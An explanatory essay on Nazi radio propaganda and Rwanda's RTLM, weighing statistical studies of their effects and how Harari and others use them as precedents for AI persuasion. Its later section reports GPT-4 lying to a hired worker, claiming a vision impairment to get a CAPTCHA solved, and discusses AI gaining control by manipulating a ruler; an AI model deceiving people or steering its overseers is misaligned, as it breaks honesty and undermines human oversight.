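# Nazi radio propaganda as a precedent for AI persuasion

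## How did the Nazis take over radio and use it?

Germany's National Socialist (Nazi) government broadcast radio propaganda to its own public from January 1933, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor, until the regime collapsed in 1945. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, oversaw the broadcasts, and his ministry controlled the German stations and promoted a cheap standard radio set, the Volksempfänger or "people's receiver". From 1939 the regime also punished people who listened to foreign stations. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could manipulate whole populations often cite this episode. Much of the popular account comes from the Nazis themselves, who had good reason to exaggerate the power of radio and their own skill with it.

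### Persuasion and signalling

Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape what people believe or do in the interest of whoever sends it. The obvious way for it to work is by persuading listeners to believe or want something different, and older definitions mostly cover only this. In *Authoritarian Propaganda*, a review of two decades of research, Huang and Chen (2026) trace that view to the political scientist Harold Lasswell in 1927 and argue that it misses much of what propaganda does.

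Above all, it misses signalling, by which a regime shows people what it wants, what it rewards and what it will leave unpunished. Huang and Chen stress the display of strength. A state that can put its slogans on every loudspeaker shows how well organised it is, and a citizen who privately thinks the slogans are rubbish may still decide that resistance is hopeless. Huang found this effect in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, in a survey experiment with messages from a Chinese government campaign. The crude messages worsened people's opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest.

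Huang and Chen add that propaganda can change what people think their neighbours believe, and that officials can use it to show loyalty to their superiors. In the German case, the distinction between persuasion and signalling matters most, because factory workers standing in silence through a Hitler speech look the same whether the speech is convincing or frightening them.

### From apolitical radio to a state channel

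Regular broadcasting in Germany began in October 1923 under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the First World War. The authorities kept politics off the air until 1929. From 1929 to 1932 the government used radio to make its own case, and political programmes took its side. In 1932 it also centralised the stations under the Interior Ministry.

The Nazis had almost no access to radio before they came to power. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, count four radio appearances by Nazi officials between 1923 and 29 January 1933. Largely kept off the air, the party tried to influence listeners instead. Eugen Hadamovsky, by then the regime's national programming director, describes this effort in *The Living Bridge* (1934). From 1930, he writes, the party took an interest in radio and built its own federation of listeners,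 led by party officials called radio wardens. The wardens' job was to break any bond between the public and the official broadcasts. Followers learned to laugh at ministers' speeches or switch them off. Hadamovsky claims that this made the republic's radio propaganda almost useless, but later studies of the vote do not support him.

When Hitler took office on 30 January 1933, his opponents had already centralised radio and made it political, so his party did not have to capture a scattered set of independent stations. In the five-week campaign before the election of 5 March, Nazi officials went on air 28 times, seven times their total for the previous nine years. Hitler made 16 of those appearances. According to Hadamovsky, the first of Hitler's mass meetings to be broadcast was the one on 10 February.

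The governing coalition won 52 per cent of the vote. In a speech to the press on 15 March, one of the *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment* (Goebbels, 1933), Goebbels said that the government would not be content with terrorising the other 48 per cent and meant to win them over. He said that neutrality was not enough and that the ministry would work on people "until they have capitulated to us". The phrase could refer to either persuasion or signalling, since people can capitulate without being convinced, although Goebbels went on to say that he also wanted ideological acceptance.

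Goebbels made his best-known claims for radio on 18 August 1933, in a speech opening the annual radio exhibition in Berlin. In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, Goebbels (1933) said that Napoleon had called the press the seventh great power and that radio was now the eighth. He said it would do for the twentieth century what newspapers had done for the nineteenth. He added that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, "without the radio and the airplane", though writers who quote this line often leave out the airplane.

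Goebbels said radio was important both to how the Nazis took power and to how they used it. Radio cannot have brought them to power, because they had appeared on it only four times in nine years. The claim about how they used power is much more plausible. Goebbels was also opening a trade fair, and in the same speech he launched an advertising campaign for new receivers and set the goal of doubling the number of listeners.

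### How Goebbels ran the stations

The Nazis first purged the radio system's staff. In the spring of 1933 the news agency JTA reported that Jewish employees had been expelled and that the radio commissioner, Krukenberg, had promised "complete purification" within ten days. *Broadcasting in Germany*, a February 1934 newspaper article from Papers Past, reports that the new government took less than five months to force out, dismiss or intern more than 100 important employees of the broadcasting companies. Nazis took their posts where that was convenient. Goebbels replaced the separate broadcasting corporations with a single national one and announced that he would abolish boards and committees in favour of the "leadership principle", under which one person gives orders and is responsible for the result.

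Goebbels's instructions on content were less crude than his reputation suggests. On 25 March 1933 he told the radio directors, "At all costs avoid being boring," and he put that rule first. He did not want them to blare military music and recite patriotic verse, because he thought listeners would notice the intention behind it and be irritated.

In 1933 the stations largely ignored this advice. König (2003), in *Mythen um den Volksempfänger* ("Myths about the People's Receiver"), notes that they carried 50 Hitler speeches that year, along with many by other dignitaries and extensive coverage of party celebrations. After that the leadership deliberately changed course. Music filled about two thirds of the schedule between 1933 and 1939, while talks and news shrank. The planners reasoned that entertainment would turn set owners into regular listeners, who would also hear the political messages,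 and that people who enjoyed German stations would not look for foreign ones. Later they came to value the entertainment itself as a way to keep the population content and attached to the regime. Political programming increased again from 1936 as the country prepared for war.

Huang and Chen cite a 2014 model by Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin that partly supports the planners' thinking. In the model, heavy media bias defeats itself because it drives away the audience the government wants to reach. Goebbels's staff knew that people listening at home could turn the radio off.

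The Nazis organised group listening because people could switch off a radio at home. Hadamovsky argued that a man alone at a microphone cannot tell whether anyone is paying attention, and that radio, despite its technical reach, is "totally ineffective" without human organisation around it. For major speeches, especially Hitler's, the regime ordered public offices, schools and state-owned firms to assemble people around loudspeakers, and "suggested" that private factories and restaurants do the same. In 1937 the party press told radio owners to open their doors and windows on national holidays so that neighbours without a set could hear.

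It is doubtful that these public broadcasts were very persuasive, since König cites reports that passers-by and customers often paid them little attention. They may have worked better as signalling, because everyone present could see that work had stopped and that nobody objected, but this is an inference from Huang and Chen's framework that König does not test. The scale also fell far short of the plans. The regime intended to put up 6,600 loudspeaker pillars within six years, covering every town of more than 12,000 people, but only Breslau ever got any, about 100 in June 1938. A special receiver for workplaces sold so slowly that the first run of 10,000 lasted until shortly before the war.

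### The people's receiver

The Volksempfänger was the centrepiece of the August 1933 exhibition. Its model number, VE 301, commemorated 30 January, the day Hitler took office. The idea was older than the regime. König finds the word in radio magazines from 1926 on, and an independent engineer had built a set under that name in 1932. The Nazis added the political will to make the whole industry produce one standard model at a fixed low price.

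The set cost 76 Reichsmarks. According to DW's *Nazi Germany* (2023), a popular overview by the German broadcaster, 100,000 sold at the exhibition's opening. Buyers could later pay through their electricity company, putting 7.25 marks down and paying 4.40 a month for 18 months, a total of 86.45 marks. Sales reached almost 1.5 million in the first two years, then fell sharply. In October 1937 the propaganda ministry conceded in an internal assessment that the sets were going mainly to minor office workers and still not reaching most weekly wage earners.

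The ministry responded in 1938 with a smaller set, the Deutscher Kleinempfänger, which cost 35 marks. The set sold 2.8 million units by 1943, and about nine in ten buyers had never owned a radio.

By then the running costs of a radio were a bigger obstacle than the price of the set. Every household with a radio owed a licence fee of 2 marks a month and also paid for electricity and a programme magazine. Roughly half of German households lived on about 160 marks a month. Cutting the fee would have brought in more poor listeners, but the fee also funded Goebbels's entire ministry, and he never cut it for everyone. The regime did reduce it to 1 mark for some welfare recipients who bought the 1938 model. Radio remained largely a middle-class medium, and König concludes that most working-class households never had a set.

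Ownership did rise steeply, though the sources disagree about how fast. Adena and colleagues have it going from 33 per cent of households in 1934 to 65 per cent in 1938. The official licence statistics that König reproduces climb more slowly:

| April of | Radio licences per 100 households |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 25.4 |
| 1934 | 29.8 |
| 1936 | 40.2 |
| 1938 | 49.2 |
| 1939 | 57.1 |
| 1941 | 65.1 |

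The regime's publicity matches the slower series. In August 1938 Hans Kriegler, president of the Reich Broadcasting Chamber, put the figure at about 54 per cent, according to a press report in German History in Documents and Images' *The Fundamentals of German Radio Programming* (1938). Kriegler was boasting at a trade fair and is unlikely to have understated the figure, so the 65 per cent probably belongs to 1941. Even the official series is a few points too high, because firms and public offices also held licences.

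König credits the Volksempfänger with about 40 per cent of the growth, but his comparison with Germany's neighbours makes that growth look less impressive. In 1941–42 Germany had 197 licensed listeners per 1,000 inhabitants, behind Sweden and Denmark and barely ahead of Britain, which had 191. In the United States, where listeners paid no fee, between 80 and 90 per cent of households had a radio. Germany had probably put more effort into winning listeners than any other country, yet it had roughly as many as would be expected of a rich northern European country.

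### Could it receive foreign stations?

The Nazis did not design the Volksempfänger to pick up only German stations, though many accounts say they did. Cooper Hewitt's *The People's Receiver* (2015), a design museum's page on the set, describes it as limited to "only the nearest local stations". König found no evidence of such a design, and the technology makes it implausible. The set covered the entire medium-wave and long-wave bands, and blocking foreign stations would have required frequency filters that differed from one transmitter area to the next. The regime also wanted listeners everywhere to receive the Deutschlandsender, its national long-wave station near Berlin. Over much of the country, a set that could do that could in principle also receive the big foreign long-wave stations.

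In tests carried out for the industry in 1933, the set received the regional station by day and, in all but one case, the Deutschlandsender. In the evening it also received the larger German and foreign stations. The Nazi radio magazine *N.S.-Funk* printed a letter from a delighted owner in Leipzig who had picked up Vienna and several foreign stations on the first evening with a primitive indoor aerial. At the time, the regime regarded long-distance reception as proof of quality.

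Reception depended heavily on the aerial and the location, and the sets had no short-wave band, so listeners couldn't hear stations overseas. The design also did little to encourage searching for other stations. Badenoch points out in *Keeping listeners 'close to home'?* that the tuning dials on most models showed only numbers, where other radios had the names of cities. One former owner recalled finding foreign stations by wedging a small stick under the loose dial.

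Because the sets could pick up foreign stations, the regime banned deliberate listening to foreign broadcasts once the war began. The decree of 1 September 1939 punished it with penal servitude, or ordinary prison in less serious cases, and the authorities confiscated the radio. The death penalty applied only to particularly serious cases of spreading foreign news that threatened the country's defence. DW confuses the two offences when it says people faced death merely for listening. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, objected to Goebbels's draft of the decree on the day war broke out, in a letter printed in Latour (1963), *Goebbels' "Außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen"*.

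The Gestapo, the secret police, made more than 2,200 arrests in the first ten months of the ban on listening to foreign stations, relying heavily on informers. That figure comes from the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (1939), which also repeats the story that the Volksempfänger could not receive foreign stations. With millions of sets in the country, 2,200 arrests were too few to stop the listening, so the ban had to work mostly through fear, which was not always enough. The historian Hensle quotes a metalworker, Ernst W., who confessed that he had kept listening to foreign stations because his curiosity was still greater than his fear.

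## How much did radio propaganda change in Germany and Rwanda?

The number of radios in Germany shows how many people the Nazis could reach, but not how much the broadcasts changed. Comparing radio owners with everyone else does not isolate the effect of the broadcasts, because owners were better off and might have voted differently anyway. Economists have instead compared places that had a clear signal with places that had a poor one. Reception depended on distance, hills and transmitter power, and so had little to do with local politics.

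### Radio and the German vote

Adena and colleagues applied this idea to 958 German districts. They calculated how well people in each place could receive the broadcasts and used this signal strength as a stand-in for listening. They compared it with local radio subscriptions to check that a better signal meant more listeners.

When the government changed in 1933, political programmes stopped favouring the republic and began to favour the Nazis, and the effect of radio on voting also changed direction. This was an unusually good test of whether the broadcasts themselves influenced voters, because if places with good reception had simply disliked the Nazis, they should have gone on disliking them in the March election.

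Adena and colleagues estimate that in the September 1930 election, each additional percentage point of households subscribing to radio lowered the Nazi vote share by 0.217 points. The average subscription rate was 18.76 per cent, which implies that radio lowered the Nazi share by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). The Nazis won 18.3 per cent, so on this estimate they would have won about 22 per cent without radio. This result contradicts Hadamovsky's boast that the party had made the republic's broadcasts almost useless.

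In March 1933 the effect reversed, and radio helped the Nazis. Each percentage point of radio subscription added 0.128 points to the Nazi vote. The average subscription rate was 22.83 per cent, so radio added about 2.9 points (0.128 × 22.83). The party won 43.9 per cent, so without radio it would have had about 41. This estimate is the weaker of the two because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If radio had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero up to one time in ten, and researchers usually require one in twenty. Both calculations are also uncertain because they extrapolate from differences between places with more and less radio to a country with none.

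Still, 2.9 points could have decided whether the governing coalition won a majority in 1933. It took 52 per cent of the vote, and would have fallen just short without radio if all the voters radio won over came from outside the coalition. But missing a majority would probably not have removed Hitler, who was already chancellor and whose government was already arresting its opponents.

To compare messages that reached different numbers of people, researchers use the persuasion rate. This is the share of people reached by a message, and not already doing what it asks, who do it because of the message. The formula is:

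*f* = [(*y*₁ − *y*₂) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)] × [1 / (1 − *y*₀)]

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the shares of people who do what the message asks where reception is good and where it is poor, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares who hear it in each place. *y*₀ is the share who would do it without any message. Suppose good reception adds 50 listeners per hundred people, and three more people per hundred vote as the broadcast asks. If 40 per hundred would have voted that way anyway, only 60 were left to persuade, so the rate is (3/50) ÷ 0.6, or 10 per cent.

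Adena and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 36.8 per cent for the anti-extremist message of 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazi message of 1933, but they caution against comparing the two figures directly. The formula divides by the number of people still open to persuasion. In 1930 these were the minority who would otherwise have voted for extremists, while in 1933 they were the larger group who would not otherwise have voted Nazi, so the same shift in votes produces a higher rate in 1930. The republic had also been broadcasting politics for more than a year, compared with five weeks for the Nazis.

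Goebbels's claim that radio brought the Nazis to power looks even weaker given this evidence. The party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, and for most of that period radio slowed its rise.

### Radio under the dictatorship

Radio did more for the Nazis once they governed. Adena and colleagues find that it helped the party enrol new members while the Nazis were consolidating the dictatorship. To measure how ordinary Germans treated Jews, they count local deportations, which they use as a sign of denunciations to the authorities. They also count antisemitic letters sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper devoted to hatred of Jews. A signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical gap between places, was associated with 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters.

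Those averages combine opposite effects in different towns. In 1349, during the Black Death, many German towns massacred their Jews, and Adena and colleagues use these pogroms as a sign of long-standing local antisemitism. The broadcasts seem to have backfired in towns that had a Jewish settlement in 1349 but no pogrom, where the same increase in signal strength was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters.

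This is hard to explain by signalling alone. Showing people that the regime rewards denunciation should encourage at least a few denunciations anywhere, and it gives nobody a reason to denounce less. Some listeners must have reacted against the message itself. *Medien und Propaganda 1933* (2023), a German journal article, reaches a similar conclusion about the media generally, arguing that Nazi messages caught on mainly because they built on values people already held.

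### Newspapers, speeches and marches

Some historians doubt that the media had much to do with the Nazis' rise. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter on the readers of the liberal publisher Ullstein, points out that people who read anti-Nazi newspapers still voted for Hitler. On this view, readers took what they wanted from a paper and ignored its advice on voting, and the years after 1929 show how weak the mass media were. The media historian Clemens Zimmermann is also sceptical about how much Nazi propaganda achieved. The Ullstein case does not contradict the radio estimates, because anti-Nazi broadcasting could take four points off the party's vote and still leave millions of listeners voting for it.

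Hitler's speeches are another test, since the popular account relies heavily on his power over a crowd. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his public appearances from 1927 to 1933. Nazi organisers chose the locations carefully, so simply comparing places he visited with places he skipped would mislead. They therefore compared how the Nazi vote changed in each group from one election to the next. The speeches made almost no difference in five parliamentary elections.

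The exception was the presidential runoff of 1932. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, a news report on the research, Hitler gained one to two percentage points where he held rallies. The campaign lasted only a month, and his opponent, the 84-year-old president Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Hitler's speeches worked best when nobody was answering them, and from 1933 his government kept opponents from answering them on the radio.

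Other kinds of Nazi campaigning may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025) uses detailed voting data to study Nazi marches through Hamburg and finds that they raised support for the party on average. But support fell in some areas after the marches, much as some towns later reacted against the antisemitic broadcasts.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsis, who made up about a tenth of the population. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, had won its audience with popular music, phone-ins and gossip. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in the country, later wrote that radio in Rwanda was "akin to the voice of God". During the genocide, RTLM's presenters urged the killers on, calling Tutsis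 cockroaches and demanding their extermination.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much RTLM added to the killing. He used mapping software to work out how much of each village could receive the station, in squares of 90 by 90 metres. Because the station's founders might have put the transmitters where they expected support, he allowed for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter, and compared villages only with others in the same commune, a small administrative district. The remaining differences in reception were mostly luck, such as whether a hill stood between the village and the transmitter. He measured participation in the killing from the records of the local *gacaca* courts, which prosecuted about 509,000 people. Some 77,000 faced charges of organised violence, mainly in militias, and the rest were ordinary civilians.

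In the 1,065 Rwandan villages Yanagizawa-Drott could study, prosecutions were 62 to 69 per cent higher with full RTLM coverage than with none. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10 per cent of the total. About 22,000 of these were in militias, or 29 per cent of all militia participants.

Most of the militia effect came from spillovers to people outside the area that received the broadcasts. Of the 22,000 who joined, 16,000 did so because nearby villages had reception and 6,000 because their own village did. The spillovers faded beyond ten kilometres, and there was no sign of them among civilians acting outside the militias. In interviews, killers describe militiamen arriving from neighbouring hills to lead bigger attacks and pressure the locals, which suggests how the spillovers worked.

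Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether any station could have had this effect simply by bringing people news. He found that reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state broadcaster, made no difference to prosecutions. He also found higher mortality in places with RTLM reception, using a household survey that did not depend on the courts. RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. He suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

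These estimates cannot separate persuasion from signalling. RTLM spread hatred, but it also told listeners that the government wanted Tutsis killed, that nobody would punish the killers or make them return what they stole, and that Hutus who refused would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man could join the killing because of a broadcast without hating his neighbours any more than before.

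### What the perpetrators said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus tested the popular belief that radio drove the genocide, starting with the reach of the station, RTLM. The killing was nationwide, but a radio technician testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter covering the capital, Kigali, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. If so, large parts of the country were out of range.

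This testimony conflicts with Yanagizawa-Drott's technical data, which came from the government's broadcasting office. The data list a 1,000-watt main transmitter on Mount Muhe, so Straus probably underestimated the coverage. But even with the stronger transmitter, only about a fifth of the population lived within reach of the signal, so Straus was still right that most of the genocide happened where people could not easily hear RTLM at home.

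Straus next compared the dates on which violence began in about two thirds of the communes with four possible maps of RTLM's range, and none of the maps fitted well. The maps were partly guesswork, so this is weaker evidence than his comparison of the broadcasts with the course of the killing. Most of the victims died in April, while the most virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. But the record is thin, since only four of the 34 broadcasts he had transcripts for definitely came from the worst month, and he accepts that others may have disappeared.

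His most direct evidence is a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the most important reason. Typically, a local official, a prominent figure or a group of violent men had recruited them in person at home, at the market or at a bar.

Convicts may lie about their motives, but few blamed the radio, even though it would have been a convenient excuse. Their answers also roughly fit Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If 85 per cent said no, 15 per cent said yes, which is not far from his 10 per cent. And a man recruited by militiamen would truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill, even if the militiamen had acted on what they heard on RTLM.

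Straus's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that radio hypnotised the nation, but much weaker evidence against an effect on one perpetrator in ten. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact" by coordinating local elites, stirring up some of the most violent men and showing everyone else that the hardliners were in charge. The perpetrators who said radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence, though they may have been the most extreme to begin with.

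### Reception is not listening

The 10 per cent figure depends on radio reception in each village. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech organisation, argues that reception is a poor guide to how many villagers listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, in markets and at their neighbours' houses. They farmed on hillsides, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militiaman spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

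If people in villages with poor reception often heard RTLM anyway, listening varied less between villages than reception did. That would normally make the station's effect look too small, because the comparison villages had heard the broadcasts too. Danning also raises the possibility that the reception figures are systematically wrong. Many families had moved to hillsides or valley bottoms under a government resettlement scheme, and if the terrain influenced their choice, the errors could bias the estimate in either direction. Danning acknowledges that the German study is less open to this objection, because Adena and colleagues could check reception against subscriptions.

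He then tested whether reception helped predict where people took part. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict participation in the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more perpetrators 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it.

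This is a good reason to doubt that the figure of 51,000 is precise, but it does not show that the true number is zero. Villages differed in many ways, so a factor that caused a tenth of the participation could still add little to a forecast of it. Danning also cites work by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes. Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on differences between villages *within* a commune, which her comparison averages out.

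Danning does not dispute that RTLM helped to kill particular people. Its presenters told killers where to find their victims and read out the licence plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. Straus accepts that such broadcasts led to attacks in and around Kigali, and the tribunal's judgment lists about ten cases. The attackers were often already killing and needed only to learn a victim's name and address.

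## What do Harari and others infer from radio about AI?

In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari treats democracies and dictatorships as different ways of moving information, and asks what AI will do to each. He focuses on who can speak to millions of people at once and who can keep track of them. His argument depends very little on how well radio persuaded people, so the limited effects that researchers found in Germany and Rwanda do not refute it.

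Harari's *Nexus* barely discusses Nazi radio. He writes about Nazism several times, but his examples of radio come mainly from the Soviet Union and, in a single sentence, Rwanda. Anyone who cites the book for the lessons of the Volksempfänger is therefore mostly supplying those lessons themselves. The index has no entry for Goebbels and lists two pages for radio, missing at least one more. One of the two listed pages contains the sentence on Rwanda. The other, also indexed under East Germany, discusses how societies choose to use a technology.

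### Mass media and the size of states

Harari sees democracy mainly as a continuing public conversation, of which elections are only a part. People must be able to hear one another and know something about matters outside their own experience. In the third century, the Roman Empire had 60 to 75 million inhabitants, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of adults could read. Syrian merchants and British shepherds had no means of debating a war together, so democracy could not have worked across the empire even if no emperor had sabotaged it. Harari knows of no large democracy before modern information technology. Newspapers began to change this, and by 1960 about 70 million Americans could watch Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy debate live on television.

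The same technology extended the reach of dictators. Harari distinguishes autocracy, in which the ruler faces practical limits but no legal ones, from totalitarianism, the attempt to control what everyone does and says, and perhaps thinks. The emperor Nero could execute aristocrats for telling jokes about him, but with only about 10,000 administrators, he could not know what people were saying in London. Stalin could address the whole Soviet Union by radio and receive daily reports from informers by telephone and telegraph.

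On this account, radio alone was not enough for a regime, because it only sent information out and the regime also needed to collect it. The Nazis also needed to collect information, and the Gestapo relied on informers to learn who was listening to foreign stations because transmitters could not detect listeners.

Harari warns against concluding that the technology determined the outcome. He writes that radio "didn't cause either Stalinist totalitarianism or American democracy", but made both possible, and that people chose between them.

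### The limits of a single centre

A state that sends all its information to one place has to make sense of it there. Harari argues that by the 1980s the ageing Soviet leadership could not do this, and the whole system stopped working because subordinates had little freedom to act on their own. The first Soviet personal computer appeared in 1984, when Americans already had 11 million. Democracies did better because they spread the work of interpreting information among many companies and institutions.

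AI might take that advantage away. More data overwhelmed human officials, but it helps a machine find patterns. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025), a review of Harari's book in the city's magazine, calls the possible result "efficient totalitarianism". Harari asks whether AI can run millions of lives from a single centre, which Soviet leaders could not do.

This step has the weakest historical support, because much of Harari's evidence is about fear rather than overload. When Stalin had a stroke in March 1953, he lay on the floor for hours before a guard dared to go in. Members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, then spent several more hours too frightened to call a doctor. His personal physician was being tortured in a cell for suggesting that Stalin needed more rest. Faster computers would not have helped, and officials who hide bad news from a dictator can also enter false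 figures into his databases, although cameras and phone records would let him check some of what they told him.

The German case supports the inference even less. Nazi rule ended because foreign armies invaded, not because Berlin had more information than it could handle. Harari himself points out that a totalitarian state built the army that defeated France and nearly defeated the Soviet Union.

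### Messages without human authors

For Harari, the largest difference between radio and AI is that radio sets were passive. A set could relay a speech or a symphony, but it could not choose or compose what it broadcast. AI can do both, so he calls it an agent, meaning that it pursues a goal and makes decisions along the way, not that it is conscious.

Harari's example is a test of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers told it to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it contacted a worker on a hiring site, who asked whether it was a robot. Though nobody had told it to lie, it replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle for it.

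AI can also form a relationship with the person it is addressing. Harari discusses Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot was conscious and lost his job after saying so in public. If a chatbot can lead someone to risk his job, Harari reasons, it might lead others to change their vote. One engineer's attachment is weak evidence about whole populations, but a chatbot does get a reply after every message, while Hadamovsky's lone speaker at the radio microphone got no response from listeners.

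### Facebook in Myanmar and radio in Rwanda

Harari's main example of software shaping history is the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2016–17 the army and Buddhist extremists killed between 7,000 and 25,000 unarmed civilians and drove about 730,000 people out of the country. Facebook was the main source of news for millions of people in Myanmar, and it was full of hatred of the Rohingya.

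Harari compares Facebook's role in Myanmar with radio's role in Rwanda. He asks why Facebook should be blamed if it is unreasonable to blame radio technology for extremists' broadcasts calling for the massacre of Tutsis. He answers that people such as the monk Wirathu wrote the hateful posts, but Facebook's algorithms chose which posts to recommend, which no radio set could do. Facebook's managers had given the software the goal of increasing "user engagement", meaning the time people spent on the site and how often they clicked or shared. By trial and error, the software found that outrage increased engagement. Facebook's own researchers estimated that 53 per cent of the videos watched in Myanmar had started without the user choosing them. Harari concludes that the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar was the first caused partly by non-human decisions, even if those decisions bore only 1 per cent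 of the blame.

Harari's comparison is lopsided because he compares Facebook's algorithms with radio sets when he should compare them with a radio station. RTLM's founders and presenters decided what went on air, much as Facebook's software determined what went to the top of the page. But RTLM's presenters wanted Tutsis dead, whereas Facebook's executives, as Harari says, barely knew that the Rohingya existed. The Myanmar case therefore suggests that a medium can spread propaganda widely without its owners wanting it to, which has no real parallel in Nazi or Rwandan radio.

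The figure of 53 per cent measures what people saw, not how much the software changed what they did. To measure that effect, researchers would need something like Yanagizawa-Drott's study of RTLM.

### How a dictator could lose control

Harari thinks that dictators too might end up subservient to an AI system that monitors everything while they have little idea what it is doing. He compares them to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him, and so lost much of his power to Sejanus. An AI in Sejanus's position would have to manipulate only one person, whereas in a democracy it would also have to get past the courts, the legislature and the press. Martin (2026), in *AI futures*, also reads Harari's book as arguing that centralised states such as Russia and China are more likely to let AI run things, while societies with many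 independent institutions have more chances to catch its mistakes.

Loss of control is also the main theme of Harari's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble. He compares AI developers to learner drivers who press the accelerator before they have found the brakes. He thinks people could handle AI if they cooperated, but says international cooperation is collapsing just when they need it, which he blames on dictators and populist leaders. Radio offers no precedent for losing control of the technology itself, because a transmitter could not act on its own, although Goebbels did have to worry about his staff, his listeners and foreign stations.

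### Speer and Huxley

The argument that technology gives dictators new power over minds long predates AI. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, made it at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, where the defendants gave their final statements on 31 August 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Speer said that Hitler's was the first dictatorship to make full use of modern technology to dominate its own country, and that radio and the loudspeaker had deprived 80 million people of independent thought. He argued that earlier dictators had needed capable assistants, even at the lowest level, who could think and act for themselves, but that modern communications let Hitler do without them and produced officials who carried out orders uncritically.

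Speer was on trial for his life, and it suited him to present the dictatorship as partly a product of machines. His claim about the audience is wrong, since many households had no radio and some listeners tuned in to foreign stations. His point about assistants is more interesting because it concerns command rather than persuasion. A ruler who can send orders directly to the lowest ranks needs fewer people in between who might question them. Harari's "digital bureaucrats" would take this further by replacing some officials altogether.

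The novelist Aldous Huxley quoted Speer at length in 1958, in a book of essays looking back on his novel *Brave New World*. Huxley thought the Nazis had almost succeeded in controlling the population by technical means, and had failed partly because they lacked time and knowledge. Since then, he wrote, would-be dictators had gained television and magnetic tape, and controlling minds was becoming a science. He thought the nightmare Speer described might soon be fully achievable.

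Huxley's case depended on Nazi methods having worked. He argued that Hitler's low opinion of crowds must contain some truth because the techniques it inspired were so effective. Selb and Munzert's results for Hitler's speeches suggest otherwise. Huxley's prediction also fared badly, since the Soviet Union had television, tape recorders and psychologists and still collapsed. This is a good reason not to infer total control from a more advanced medium alone, though it does not prove that AI will fail to give would-be dictators that control.

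### Persuasion, capture and slow democracies

Recent comparisons between Nazi propaganda and AI often conflate three claims: that a new medium persuades people better than the old ones, that a state can take control of it, and that democracies adapt to it too late. These claims need different evidence, and the German case supports some better than others.

The claim about persuasion is prominent in *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Frances, 2026), an interview between two American psychiatrists. Allen Frances describes chatbots as a propaganda tool beyond Goebbels's reach. Joseph Pierre explains that chatbots produce propaganda cheaply and in huge quantities, can tailor it to personal data, and are trusted too much. As evidence of this trust, he cites a Pew Research Center survey in which most people searching on Google accepted the AI summary without clicking through to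 the sources. But people may skip the sources because a summary is convenient, and skipping them does not show that the summary changed their minds.

Frances also assumes that the Nazis brainwashed Germany. If Goebbels's broadcasts had less effect than that, a chatbot could be more persuasive than they were and still fall far short of brainwashing a country. Pierre is more cautious and concedes that moral panics tend to follow new technologies.

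In *After the Eighth Great Power*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, focuses on the capture of radio. She argues that radio mattered because it gave the regime a single channel to the whole nation, and notes that coup plotters between the wars targeted the presidential palace first and the radio station second. She exaggerates how quickly radio reached people. She says that within months millions of homes in remote villages heard the same voice from Berlin, but most German households still had no radio then. Her central point still holds, because the Nazis gained the stations along with the government.

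Klaassen sees a different danger in AI. Radio let one voice drown out the others, but she fears that people will stop trusting evidence of any kind because generative AI lets anyone fabricate almost any version of events. She admits that the large numbers of convincing fakes people expected have not quite arrived. Studies of recent elections suggest that misleading captions and clipped videos are still more common than sophisticated AI fakes.

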